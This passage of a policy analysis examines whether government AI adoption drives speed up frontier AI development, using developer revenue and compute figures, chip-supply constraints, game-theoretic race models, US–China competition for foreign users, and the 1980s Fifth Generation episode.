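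Governments also hold back rules because of ordinary economic competition, without any talk of beating China. Britain put off a comprehensive AI bill because ministers feared that prescriptive rules would scare away investors, according to Abiri.

Race framing probably plays only a supporting role. It gives people who already want fewer rules a patriotic reason to offer. One person quoted by ArcaMax said "the competition itself is real", but that people use the story to get policies adopted that ought to stand on their own merits. The framing could tip a close decision, though the votes on state laws weren't close.

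The most direct sign that the race framing has an independent effect comes from China, where American lobbyists have little say over the rules. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, and it doesn't show that Beijing weakened any rule. But if the participant was right, the framing may do more to weaken safeguards abroad than it has in American state governments.

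## Does wider use pay for faster frontier development, or compete with it for chips?

Customers' payments help developers buy chips for their next model, but serving those customers also takes chips. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether a developer with more customers can get more chips.

### From a subscription to a training run

Epoch AI, working from press reports published near the end of 2025, puts Anthropic's revenue for that year at $4.5 billion. Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on compute to run models for customers, which left $1.8 billion. It spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training. Revenue from customers therefore covered less than half of the research and training compute, even before salaries, and investors covered the rest.

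On those figures, when a new customer paid Anthropic $100, the company had about $40 left for everything else, including research. The sale also gave investors slightly more reason to expect other customers to follow.

The developer's share of a customer's spending depends on where the customer buys. Many organisations use AI models through a large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives the cloud companies around half of its gross margin (revenue minus the cost of running the models) on such sales. OpenAI used to receive 20 percent of the revenue when Microsoft ran its models for customers, but it has received none since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. A ministry that adopts OpenAI's models through Microsoft may therefore add nothing to OpenAI's research budget, though Microsoft can spend the money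 on data centres.

In 2025, research and training took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending and roughly half of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI's spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. If research and training still took half, they would get about $25 billion of that, more than all OpenAI spent on cloud compute in 2025.

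### Present sales or future ones?

OpenAI's sales can't yet pay for its frontier development. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, almost 50 percent more than in the second. By the company's adjusted measure, its operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Revenue for the first three quarters was roughly $22 billion. Even if fourth-quarter revenue matches the $50 billion annual pace OpenAI reported for the end of September, the year's total will be about $35 billion, well short of the planned spending on compute alone.

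Investors make up the difference because they expect more customers in the future. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualised revenue. The first part of that round brought in $11 billion, more than the company's third-quarter revenue. At that valuation, selling another 1 percent of the company would raise about $12.5 billion.

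Anthropic is closer than OpenAI to covering its costs from revenue. It had third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

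In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before fees. At the third-quarter rate, its customers would take ten or eleven months to pay that much.

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Anthropic's commitments for future compute and infrastructure at between $542 billion and $567 billion. That is about eight years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although some of the contracts run for as long as 20 years. Mowshowitz puts the total at about $800 billion. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, thinks the company can become reliably profitable but cannot tell from the prospectus whether it can grow fast enough to pay for this compute.

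So expected adoption matters more than present sales, clearly at OpenAI and, for contracts that start in the next few years, at Anthropic too. An adoption drive could therefore speed up frontier development by raising expectations of future use, even if it brings in little revenue now. The near-free federal deals brought developers hardly any income, but a developer could still tell investors that millions of government employees have access to its product. A state that promises to put AI agents everywhere by 2030 might likewise persuade a lender that a planned data centre will have users.

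There is little sign that investors think this way. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Investors also have much firmer evidence of demand than a government target. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculate that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. At that pace, their combined revenue grew 5 percent every nine or ten days. Anthropic's growth has since slowed, but an adoption drive would still have to be very successful for its effect to be visible in the companies' accounts.

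More money would also change little if developers already have enough. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. If the obstacle is instead a shortage of chips or of power to run them, a developer with more money would mostly bid up prices.

That could change quickly. Epoch AI projects in *The finances of AI* that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will outpace their cash inflows by the end of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money. Lenders who doubted future demand could then halt data centre construction within a year or two. In such a slump, a government's promise to buy AI would be worth much more to developers than it is now, which would strengthen the case that an adoption drive supports frontier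 development.

### Two estimates of the money effect

Suppose the government signs a contract with OpenAI with a ceiling of $200 million, and agencies spend the full amount within a year. The contract would be large by civilian standards, at about a fifth of the potential value of all the civilian AI contracts that Denford and colleagues found. It would add 0.4 percent to annual revenue of $50 billion and pay for about a day and a half of the compute that OpenAI planned to buy in 2026.

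The contract remains small under other reasonable assumptions. If agencies took two years to spend the money, it would add 0.2 percent to OpenAI's annualised revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, points out that OpenAI had given investors an annualised figure of $70 billion only a month before it reported $50 billion, and using the higher figure gives 0.3 percent. The date makes a bigger difference, since the same contract would have added 1.5 percent in August 2025, when OpenAI's annualised revenue was $13 billion. When a developer's revenue grows this fast, government purchases have to grow just as fast to remain the same share of it.

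If each of the 3.5 million federal employees covered by the cheap deals had a subscription at an assumed $20 a month, and all the money went to OpenAI, its revenue would rise by 1.7 percent. An increase of 5 percent, or $2.5 billion a year, would take more than 10 million subscriptions. That is more than the federal government could supply, but a national drive that also brought in hospitals, schools and small firms might reach it. Agents that run all day and are billed by the token could bring in the same sum from far fewer people.

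How much sooner would 5 percent more revenue bring the next frontier model? Assume that the developer's training budget also rises by 5 percent, that it can buy the extra compute at the usual price, and that its compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year. With the drive, it has 1.05 times as much compute at every date as it would have had without it. It therefore reaches any given level of compute earlier by a time t, in years, where

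4^t = 1.05, so t = ln 1.05 / ln 4 ≈ 0.035

That is about 13 days. The general formula, in years, is ln(1 + b) / ln g, where b is the fractional rise in the budget and g is the factor by which compute grows each year.

Estimates of g differ. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's data-centre capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year if it reached 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which is one way to read the company's forecast.

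| Rise in training budget | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Threefold | Fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (the $200 million contract) | 1.6 days | 1.3 days | 1.1 days |
| 5% | 19 days | 16 days | 13 days |
| 20% | 73 days | 61 days | 48 days |

The gains look small because compute grows so fast even without an adoption drive. For comparison, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. If compute growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, a 5 percent rise would be worth about six weeks of growth, which is another reason a drive would matter more in a slump.

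The 13 days are a one-off gain. A developer whose budget is permanently 5 percent higher stays 13 days ahead of where it would have been, but doesn't gain another 13 days every year. The gain would grow only if the drive kept raising the budget. With an additional 5 percent each year for three years, the developer would end up about 39 days ahead.

The estimate could be too low, mainly because investors might also respond to the new customers. If they took those customers as a sign that many more were coming and put in enough capital to raise the training budget by 20 percent, the gain would be seven to ten weeks. That is a meaningful lead when competitors release new models every few months, but the investors' response would have to be four times as large as the customers'. The estimate could just as easily be too high, because it assumes that the developer can get the extra chips.

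### When customers take the chips

Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, described the effect of a chip shortage at a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026. He said that meeting delivery requirements alone consumed "the vast majority of our compute", in the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, while OpenAI and others were putting a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research. Lin guessed that the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China.

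When a developer in Lin's position is short of chips, a small rise in use can cause a much larger percentage cut in research compute. Suppose that serving customers takes 80 percent of its compute and research gets the other 20 (Lin gave no figure). If an adoption drive raises use by 5 percent and the developer can't add chips, serving will take 84 percent and research will get 16, a fifth less than before.

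The same rise would have a smaller effect on a developer like OpenAI in 2025, which split its compute about evenly between serving and research. Serving would go from 50 to 52.5 percent of compute and research from 50 to 47.5, so research compute would fall by 5 percent. With compute growing fourfold a year, that is a delay of about 13 or 14 days. The developer would gain almost exactly as much time if the new customers' money bought it 5 percent more chips. Whether such a company speeds up or slows down therefore depends on chip supply, and the change is about two weeks in either case.

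Lin's remark is good evidence that customers can crowd out research, since he was in a position to know. It is weaker evidence that fewer customers would have given his researchers more chips. Alibaba, which is also a cloud company, could have rented the spare machines to somebody else, and it would have had less reason to pay for Qwen if nobody used it. American export controls also limit which chips Alibaba can buy, so its experience may not apply to developers that can order as many as they can pay for. Lin also saw a benefit in scarcity, because he thought that rich developers waste chips on training runs that turn out to be useless, while poor ones have to make their algorithms and machines work well together.

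Elsewhere, the supply of chips is nearly fixed over a few months, because a developer has to work with what it has already contracted for. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year, some of it for later capacity, and that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

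Those shortages also lead companies to build more. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's contracts include capacity that comes into service between 2028 and 2031. According to Forlini, Anthropic has also begun to lease data centres that partners set up for it, at a total rent of $125.2 billion over five years. It made these commitments because it expects customers, but if fewer come, it can train models on the same machines. Heavy use this year can therefore take chips from research but leave the developer with many more in 2029.

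An individual developer can escape a shortage sooner by outbidding others for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have lately been taking a growing share of the world's supply. When their customers multiply, universities and smaller companies may no longer be able to afford to rent chips, while the leading developers' own research may be unaffected. In that case, an adoption drive could concentrate frontier development among fewer developers without slowing it.

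AI developers can't always get more compute by outbidding others, because the sellers are also competitors. Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it warned in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". If a drive persuaded millions of people to use Google's Gemini, Google might keep more of its chips for itself. Anthropic would then lose compute without earning any revenue from those users.

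Better technology also reduces the number of chips each customer needs. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could run almost 1.8 times as much agent work. If use had stayed the same, developers could have moved many chips from serving customers to research. But Axios reports that use is growing faster than costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

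Some chips that serve customers could not be used for research. When an organisation uses Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic may not control the machines and so may be unable to use them for research. Epoch AI estimates that such use took up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Adoption by this route takes less compute from research than the arithmetic above implies, but it also brings the developer less money.

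Over a single year, serving customers could plausibly take more compute from research than the revenue adds at a developer that is short of chips, as Alibaba seemed to be. Over three or four years, the revenue should usually add more than customers take where developers are free to buy chips, because new capacity has time to arrive. OpenAI's record fits this, since its research compute grew even as research's share of the total fell. But the record doesn't establish that wider use increased research compute, because nobody has yet shown how much OpenAI's researchers would have had with fewer customers.

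Outsiders may soon have better data on how developers allocate their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report this allocation, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own. If several developers published such figures every quarter, anyone could check whether research lost chips after a jump in demand and how long it took to get them back.

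### What more research money buys

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, account for a small fraction of spending on research compute. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to other research, including experiments. If an adoption drive raised a developer's research budget by 5 percent, much of the increase would probably go to testing ideas, many of which would fail, rather than directly to training larger models.

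Those ideas seem to matter more than size. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress, or finding methods that get more ability out of the same compute, had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

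This weakens the second estimate, which is that a developer would reach a certain amount of compute 13 days sooner. If better methods account for most of the gains, the developer won't also reach the next level of ability 13 days sooner. Researchers may find a better method at any time, regardless of the company's recent earnings.

But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work. In Gan's model, quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research. As a rough estimate, then, 5 percent more research compute would raise the pace by about 2.5 percent, or nine days' extra progress in a year. Unlike the 13 days, this gain would recur each year for as long as research compute stayed 5 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. A developer short of good ideas rather than chips would gain less.

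On the panel with Lin, Tang Jie, chief scientist at the Chinese developer Zhipu, asked whether a small improvement is worth another one or two billion dollars of scaling, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. He wanted developers to measure how much intelligence they gain for the resources they put in. If returns to scale are falling, as he believes, each extra dollar from customers buys less progress than the last, unless researchers find a new method.

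Which models customers pay for may influence frontier development more than how much they pay. Azhar reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Some of those customers may have switched only because a new model was available, and would have managed with the old one. Even so, a company that earns most of its money from new models has a strong reason to keep producing them. An adoption drive that brings in more such customers makes pausing costlier for the company.

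Yao Shunyu, a researcher at the Chinese internet company Tencent who used to work at OpenAI, explained on the same panel why businesses might insist on the newest model. If a well-paid engineer has ten tasks a day, and the best model gets nine right while a weaker one gets five, fixing the extra mistakes takes time and money. He expects businesses to pay only for the best model, but thinks most consumers don't need one that can reason about advanced mathematics. A drive aimed at software firms would therefore reward frontier development much more than one that gave pensioners a chatbot.

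Customer demand can also draw research away from general ability. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer MiniMax put about 40 percent of its 2025 training compute into Hailuo 02, a video model, though the uncertainty is wide. The Hailuo models brought in about a third of the company's revenue. Demand for video is a likely reason MiniMax didn't use that compute to train a stronger general model.

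Yao also thought that a business could get ten or even a hundred times the return from the same model by deploying it better. A drive that taught firms to do this could raise a developer's revenue without a new model, and the developer could spend the extra money on training one.

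## Does one country's adoption drive provoke another's?

Even if an adoption drive brings frontier developers little money, it could speed up their work by alarming another government. A simple game theory model shows when a government would have reason to rush its own adoption.

### When rushing pays

Suppose two states each choose between steady and rushed adoption. Steady adoption is worth 3 to a state, and rushed adoption is worth 2 because hurried agencies install tools that cause accidents. If neither state cares about being ahead, each adopts steadily whatever the other does.

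Now suppose that when only one state rushes, it gains d for being ahead and its rival loses d for being behind. Each entry in the table is the payoff to the state choosing the row.

| | Rival is steady | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady** | 3 | 3 − d |
| **Rushed** | 2 + d | 2 |

A state does better by rushing against a steady rival if 2 + d is more than 3, and against a rushing rival if 2 is more than 3 − d. Both conditions hold when d is more than 1. Both states then rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed steady. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

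In this game, race framing matters only if it pushes d past 1. A speech that raises d from 0.2 to 0.8 changes nothing, and neither does one that raises it from 3 to 5, because both states would have rushed anyway. The threshold is the value a state loses to accidents by rushing. If that loss were only 0.2, any d above 0.2 would be enough, so a government that never hears about its agencies' failures will rush more readily.

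The two states may also place different values on being ahead. If d is 2 for Washington and 0.5 for Beijing, Washington rushes and Beijing stays steady, because Beijing gets 2.5 if it falls behind and would get only 2 if it rushed too.

In this model, neither state provokes the other, because a state with d above 1 would rush whatever its rival did. Provocation requires a state's best choice to depend on what its rival does, which can happen if governments dislike being behind more than they like being ahead. Suppose being ahead adds 0.5 to a state's payoff and being behind subtracts 1.5. A state then does better to stay steady if its rival is steady (3 against 2.5) and to rush if its rival rushes (2 against 1.5). It should therefore rush if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so.

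In this version, boasting about a national AI race could start a rush that neither government wanted, and believable reassurance could prevent one. This version probably describes real governments better. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race also took more risks after their rivals had done so.

### Race models and ordinary adoption

The best-known formal models are about building a dangerous technology, and they support some of this reasoning. The technical report *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced one such model, of a race between teams, and also examined what happens when competitors know more about each other. In that model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and a high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking.

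Start with n teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that cuts its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where e is enmity. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = µ / (en)

With two teams, µ = 1 and the maximum enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

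If every team's capability is public, the leading team cuts its safety just far enough to stop the second from challenging it. Its safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, so a team with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1 chooses safety of 0.2. The average lead between two teams is a third, so the chance of disaster at that level of enmity is 67 percent. Halving enmity lowers the risk to 42 percent when capabilities are public and to zero when teams have no information about them.

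More information can make a race less dangerous. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) notes that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, so an accurate report could calm it. A state may also give up if it learns that it is too far behind to catch up.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe reached a related result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is close behind cuts corners on safety for a chance at the lead. They also found that making a technology safer can backfire, because states may respond by deploying riskier versions of it. A tax office could similarly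 respond to a more reliable AI agent by letting it issue refunds by itself.

These models assume several things that may not be true of adoption, including that the winner of the race gets a prize the others can't have. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that, in its model, a sizeable advantage for the winner keeps everyone racing however large the possible catastrophe is. Without such an advantage, standard investment theory favors waiting when a costly decision can't be undone and may go wrong. A health ministry choosing a diagnostic tool is much closer to the second case, because the tool will still be on sale next year, whatever hospitals abroad have bought.

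The models also assume that a disaster hurts everybody. In such a race, caution protects a state less, because a reckless rival can ruin it anyway. But if an American hospital installs a faulty triage tool, the victims are American patients. China keeps the full benefit of its own caution and can learn from the mistake. (There are exceptions, such as an insecure agent in a bank that gives criminals a way into other countries' payment systems.)

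*To regulate or not* (2019) models something closer to ordinary adoption. Players who skip safety precautions move faster than those who take them, but the risk falls only on the players who skip them. But all the players are still racing through a fixed number of steps towards AI supremacy in some field, whereas adoption has no final step.

Enmity may be the least realistic assumption for civilian AI use. When one country's factories become more productive, buyers in other countries often get cheaper goods, so a rival's success can benefit them. Civilian adoption therefore gives a government little reason to set d above 1 unless its leaders already see productivity as a contest.

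The fear of being behind might also be fairly easy to reduce. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A leader in AI adoption could share accident reports and test methods, which would be a much smaller sacrifice than sharing chips or model weights.

### The reasons governments give

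The White House has ordered its defense and intelligence agencies to respond to rivals' AI adoption. In the Action Plan, which AGORA reproduces, it told the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to keep comparing how far American, competing and hostile security establishments have adopted AI tools. The department and the intelligence agencies must then have a way to continuously adapt their own adoption programmes to the results.

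Through this standing procedure, one country's adoption can change another's, although the White House didn't say in which direction. An assessment might find that a rival's agencies are using AI less than American officials feared, or that a rushed system failed, and either finding would be a reason to take more time. But officials who want a bigger budget benefit more from a finding that they are behind. The order covers only military and intelligence agencies, so it doesn't direct hospitals, schools or factories to keep up with China.

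Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, suggest that AI arms races might follow once a rival's relative AI power becomes a focus of decisions, and the American comparisons make it one. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects, not yet a simulation, so it explains how such a race could start but doesn't show that one has. They propose to measure a nation's power in AI agents by its computing capacity to run them and its number of frontier models. By that measure, a data centre that serves Chinese hospitals would count as a gain in Chinese power.

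For civilian adoption, the White House gave domestic reasons, such as distrust of AI and complicated rules. These were probably not cover for a race, because elsewhere in the plan the White House named rivals freely when it thought the United States was behind. It complained that China had rapidly built out its electricity grid while American capacity stagnated, and that other countries, including adversaries, had "raced ahead of us" in collecting scientific data. If Chinese hospitals' use of AI had worried the White House, it would probably have mentioned it. The plan's opening remarks about a race for dominance apply to everything that follows, but they don't mention anyone's adoption of AI.

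China's AI+ document names no rival and focuses on the economy and public services. It is unlikely to be a response to the American plan, because officials would have had only about a month to write instructions for every province and ministry, and their approach has a long domestic history. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) traces the document's support for open-source software to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015.

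Neither government, then, cites the other country's civilian uptake as the reason for its programme. Presidents Trump and Xi don't seem to dwell on uptake either. Their AI discussions in September and November 2026 focused on the frontier, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026). This is what one would expect if each government worries mainly about the other's best models and regards the other's use of chatbots in schools as a domestic matter. Governments don't publish all their fears, though, so private briefings could show otherwise.

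### The contest for foreign users

Abroad, the rivalry over adoption is explicit. The White House wrote in the Action Plan that failing to meet foreign demand for AI would cause countries "to turn to our rivals", and it wanted to stop those rivals from making American allies dependent on them. This is the stated reason for the export packages the Commerce Department has since chosen. In the game, d is larger abroad than at home, because a ministry in Nairobi that builds its services on Alibaba's Qwen may have no reason to pay for Google's Gemini.

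China was already courting these users. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) cites a foreign ministry programme from September 2024, ten months before the Action Plan, for sharing open-weight models, expertise and digital infrastructure with developing countries. The timing is consistent with China's effort having provoked the American one, though American companies wanted foreign customers anyway.

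Osaji argues that Beijing is seeking dominance through widespread use and is therefore favouring models that are cheap, open and easy to export. He puts the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at about $1.71 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about $11.25, more than six times as much. Newer models have since replaced both. He may overstate how coordinated Chinese policy is. Chinese developers had strong commercial reasons to save on chips, and cheap models would have sold well abroad without diplomatic help.

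Foreign use is considerable. Munga reports that developers have published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 83,000 of Google's models. These figures count models rather than users, so a version nobody uses counts as much as one that many people rely on.

Munga, who studies Africa at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Washington would be wrong to conclude from the popularity of Chinese models that their users are choosing China. African developers choose models by cost, access and fit. The makers of Sunflower, a multilingual language model from Uganda, built it on Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train but need less computing power to run. They can also fit on a phone and handle speech, which matters where many people can't read.

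If users can switch this easily, losing them is less serious than the White House implied, because a better product can win them back. Easy switching would also mean that nobody wins them for good, so a government that cares about foreign users would have a reason to keep trying indefinitely.

The Ugandan example also suggests that this contest gives countries little reason to scale frontier models. Sunflower's developers wanted a model that was cheap to run and could be trained for speech, and a larger frontier model would have given them neither. A country that wanted more such users would attract more of them with small open models than with larger frontier ones. The contest still encourages some frontier scaling, because developers often use their largest models to help train small ones, and some foreign customers, such as banks that want software agents, will insist on the strongest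 model available.

American commentators alarmed by Chinese models abroad don't necessarily call for a faster race either. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, warn that cheap Chinese models bring security risks and could entrench Chinese technical standards, which would raise American companies' costs. They want Washington to take part in international rule-making instead of leaving it to Beijing. Diplomats can compete with China in this way without anyone training a model sooner.

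### Chip controls and open models

Chinese developers may have turned to open models partly because the United States restricted their access to advanced chips. Jin and colleagues tested this by counting forks of software related to large language models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes in order to modify it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The gap was widest around export controls that directly limited access to computing power.

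After the controls of October 2022, research in China shifted in a similar direction, towards subjects useful to developers with few chips, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently.

This is evidence of a link but doesn't prove a cause, because a popular new model released in the same weeks as an export rule would also produce a burst of forks. Both governments had promoted open-source AI before the main chip controls, so the controls can't have started China's policy. They could still have made it more attractive, because nobody can cut off a model that is already on a company's own machines. Huawei had faced a similar cutoff when it lost access to parts of Google's Android system, and it developed its own open operating system.

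If the link is causal, the United States and China have been provoking each other for several years, but not by using AI at home. Washington limited China's access to chips to slow its frontier developers. Some of those developers put more effort into cheap open models, which spread abroad, and the White House then cited foreign dependence on rivals as a reason to export American AI. Much of the provocation came from the chip limits, and one result was a competition for foreign users.

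### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Governments have reacted to a foreign AI programme before. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year plan, launched in 1982, to develop new hardware and AI software. In *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, Garvey (2020) credits the project with setting off a global AI arms race that lasted more than a decade.

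The programmes launched in response had larger budgets than the original project. The budgets in the table come from Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018); DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), which was the American programme's founding plan; and Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986).

| Programme | Planned spending | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | $500 million over ten years | $50 million |
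| Strategic Computing, United States | $600 million over the first five years | $120 million |
| Alvey Programme, Britain | £350 million over five years | £70 million |
| ESPRIT, European Community | $1.5 billion over five years | $300 million |

The European programmes covered information technology in general, so the comparison exaggerates how much more Europe spent on AI. US companies also formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which had 21 members by 1985.

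In Britain, the link to Japan is well documented. John Alvey, the British Telecom executive who led the government's inquiry, wrote that ministers had set up his committee in response to the Japanese programme (Alvey (1983), in *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*). According to Hansard (1982), the record of Parliament, the minister responsible told MPs that the term "fifth generation" came from Japan, but he justified the committee by the technology's likely importance to British industry and the fragmentary support it was getting. Both explanations could be true, since a government may act on a long-standing domestic problem only when a foreign programme makes it embarrassing.

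The American case shows more clearly how alarm about Japan worked. In its plan for Strategic Computing, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, justified the programme by the needs of the battlefield and recent advances in AI and microelectronics. The plan's summary doesn't mention Japan. But DARPA also needed money from Congress, and Roland's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), finds that the argument about Japan did the most to persuade legislators, although it was the one that Robert Kahn and Robert Cooper, the DARPA officials behind the programme, believed in least.

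Much of the alarm came from Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher whose field had lost much of its funding. Garvey recounts that Feigenbaum gave a speech in Tokyo praising the project and calling for more international collaboration, then went home and toured computer science departments to warn of the danger. In a 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck, he argued that the project could make Japan the dominant industrial power. Other computer scientists called him "chicken little", but Congress listened. In April 1983 a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper had asked for $50 million for the first year, and the staff member recommended substantially more.

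DARPA would probably have started a programme like this without Japan, since it had military reasons and a proposal of its own. The Japanese threat probably made the programme bigger and easier to approve. It also led Congress in 1984 to cut the antitrust liability of joint research ventures to a third of its normal level, which helped American companies work together as Japanese ones did.

The threat was mostly imaginary. According to Garvey, the Japanese project was basic research and included no plans for a commercial product, let alone for taking over the world's computer industry. By the late 1980s the AI boom was fading in both Japan and the United States. Americans then called the Japanese project a failure but judged their own programmes less strictly. One person at a conference on the American Strategic Computing programme gave "We've got the money" as the reason it was already a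 success.

Governments also copied a useful way of organising research. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that the European delegations at the Tokyo conference concluded that Japan organised industrial research better than they did. European companies and universities had barely worked together before, but joint research then became the standard way to spend public money. He attributes ESPRIT to that conference. Garvey says instead that the size of the American budget inspired it, which would mean that Europe was partly responding to America's response to Japan. Both could be true if Europeans got the idea from the conference and decided how much to spend based on the American budget.

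The episode is strong evidence that one country's AI programme can provoke others, even between allies and even when the supposed threat is weak. But Japan and its rivals were all trying to build better computers, not to get more offices to use the ones they already had. If countries usually respond in kind, a drive to put AI into schools and factories should lead mainly to similar drives elsewhere.

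The risk is that somebody presents the adoption drive as something else, as Feigenbaum did with a Japanese research project. Legislators may hear about a rival's AI use from people with something to sell. In 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that America had to win a race to spread its technology as well as a race to innovate. Microsoft earns money from both, so, like Feigenbaum, it stood to gain from its advice, though that doesn't necessarily make the advice wrong. Garvey wrote in 2018 that the Chinese threat, unlike Japan's, might have some substance, because China had published a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

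## Is military adoption a special case?

The White House has ordered only its armed forces and intelligence agencies to measure their use of AI against that of their rivals. This makes some sense, because much of what an army gains from AI is an advantage over another army. A hospital that reads X-rays faster is better off regardless of what hospitals in Shanghai do, but an air-defence system that spots missiles faster gains little if the enemy's missiles have improved just as much. In the game of steady and rushed adoption, the value of being ahead, d, is small for the hospital but may be most of the payoff for the air-defence system.

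Plenty of military AI would be useful even without an opponent. Armies run payrolls and order spare parts, and predicting when a truck will break down saves money. But the Defense Department accounts for nearly all of the potential value of federal AI contracts. If even a fiftieth of that value went to systems meant to outdo an opponent, that share would be worth more than all civilian agencies' AI contracts combined.

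Military users also have more reason to want the newest model at once. A team defending a military network can't wait a year for a better model, as a payroll office can, if attackers may already have it. Weapons don't always need a frontier model, though. A drone has to recognise a vehicle using a chip it can carry, often without a radio link, so a small, fast model suits it better. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command to unite American drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command could therefore add a great deal of military AI without doing much for frontier scaling.

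The hardest problem is that rivals can't see how careful an army is with AI. Satellite images can show how many drones are on an airfield, but not whether the drones need an operator's approval to fire, which may depend on a software setting. A government that fears falling behind may therefore rush only because it guesses that its rival is rushing.

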